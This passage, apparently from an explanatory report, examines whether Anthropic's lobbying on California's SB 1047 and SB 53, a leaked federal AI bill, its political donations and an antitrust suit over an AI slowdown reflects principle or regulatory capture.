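| Federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | State governments | Opposed it | Large technology companies lobbied for it; the Senate removed it, 99–1 |
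| California SB 53 (2025) | Mainly AI developers with over $500 million in revenue | Endorsed it | Technology trade groups opposed it; it became law |

None of these positions looks like an attempt to burden small competitors. Both California bills were aimed at companies like Anthropic, and its richest rivals fought SB 1047, which they would have had less reason to do if it protected them. Regulatory capture could still happen less directly, if rules discouraged a growing company from crossing the revenue threshold or weighed more heavily on developers that let anyone download their models and can't control what users do with them. But those effects are much weaker than the one Sacks described.

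### Whether Anthropic weakened the bills

The Center for AI Safety makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. The main example is SB 1047, which originally would have created a new state agency and let California sue a developer before any disaster had happened. In July 2024 Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove both provisions. In August, after they had made some of its changes, it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Lansing wrote that the company "publicly opposed" SB 1047, which describes its position in July but leaves out the August letter.

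On December 7, 2026, Amodei described his work on SB 1047 in a reply to a critic of Anthropic's lobbying. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) carries the whole post in Chinese translation. He wrote that the original bill had no chance of becoming law unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and that every large company hated it. He said he therefore spent weeks rereading the bill, sounding out the other companies and writing alternatives, and nearly persuaded the industry to soften its opposition. He said he then phoned the governor to repeat Anthropic's cautious support. He also recalled that an investor had made an extreme threat against the company to get it to oppose the bill outright.

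This is a believable account of a compromise, but it comes from the person whose motives are in question. Newsom vetoed the weaker bill anyway, so the changes did not achieve what Amodei says they were for. They would also have reduced Anthropic's legal risk. Still, a company that only wanted to avoid regulation could have joined OpenAI, Google and Meta in opposing the bill, which would have been easier and pleased its investor.

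His account of SB 53 is similar. He said Anthropic had drafted a stronger version, but that the bill's author had to compromise to keep at least one other large AI company neutral. He wrote that the company later pushed for stronger laws in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also claimed a key role in Illinois, where he said the result was the strictest AI law in the country. He thinks this lobbying is partly why some government departments have been hostile to Anthropic. If he is right, supporting regulation did the company some harm, although the Pentagon gave other reasons for its actions.

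### The leaked federal bill

What Anthropic asks for in private is a better test. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, described its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

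Outside evaluators would inspect the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. AI companies could choose and pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft set no standards for who could be an evaluator. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest inspection at the lowest price.

Congress already had another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Critics thought Anthropic's draft was much weaker. Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was, and that it looked like "business interests winning out" over safety. Anthropic at first defended the draft, with a spokesperson saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should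 act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026).

The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including those on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law (Sunil 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Whether the draft contradicted that request depends on whether it was rigorous enough to replace the state laws it would have overridden.

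Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended most of the draft bill but agreed to revise the section on state laws. In his reply, quoted in full in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that the thresholds came from California law and that the power to stop a model was "substantial" enough to need protection against abuse. Mowshowitz answered that the government must be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it, because some AI disasters can't be undone. He also thought the draft put Anthropic's business first.

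Anthropic had just experienced the alternative in June, when the government forced it to take its best models offline without publicly explaining the threat. It therefore had both a selfish and a principled reason to want a judge involved. Amodei gave another reason in December, arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models may get careless because it never has to justify itself, whereas one that must convince a court has to be rigorous. That may be true of routine decisions, but it is less convincing in an emergency, when a court might need days to understand the evidence.

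Amodei admitted that the section on state laws was too broad and that Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill. He said he had never read it, because the company saw it as a quick translation of its published proposals, not a serious attempt to pass a law. He also insisted that Anthropic asks for the same things in private as in public, but by its own admission it had not done so on state laws. The mistake would have benefited the company by leaving it fewer state rules to follow. It may have been carelessness, but one might expect a company that considers these laws vital to read its own draft before giving it to Congress.

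His latest position is much stricter. He now supports mandatory testing and audits, employee-like access for outside evaluators, and a waiting period to slow down AI systems that improve other AI systems. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. If Anthropic lobbies for a bill with those terms and accepts the delays to its own models, it will have a good answer to the charge that the regulation it supports is self-serving.

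### Political spending

Both sides of the regulation debate have paid for political campaigns. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state rules, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, two weeks before the refusal, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Amodei wrote in December that the company had funded groups specifically to counter Leading the Future.

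By those figures, the opponents of regulation had about six times as much money as Anthropic had given. The donation shows that Anthropic wanted the rules badly enough to spend money on them, but a company seeking regulatory capture would do the same. The content of the rules is what distinguishes principle from capture, and so far the laws Anthropic has backed would restrict it more than they would restrict any startup.

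### The lawsuit over a slowdown

AI companies have been accused of self-interest even for supporting a slowdown. On September 18, 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get a worse product. A company may decide on its own to slow down, and several may say similar things in public, so the subscribers have to show that the companies agreed.

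The suspicion of a cartel has some basis. AI companies spend enormous sums trying to stay ahead of each other, and a joint slowdown would let them all save money while keeping their customers. It might also protect the leaders if the companies chasing them had to slow down too. But Amodei had openly asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, which he would be unlikely to do if he were already running a secret cartel. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

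The same law makes it harder for Anthropic to replace the promise it dropped in February. The company says it can't safely pause alone, but agreeing with competitors to pause together could break the law. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what companies may discuss. A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid the problem, because companies would be following the law rather than a private agreement.
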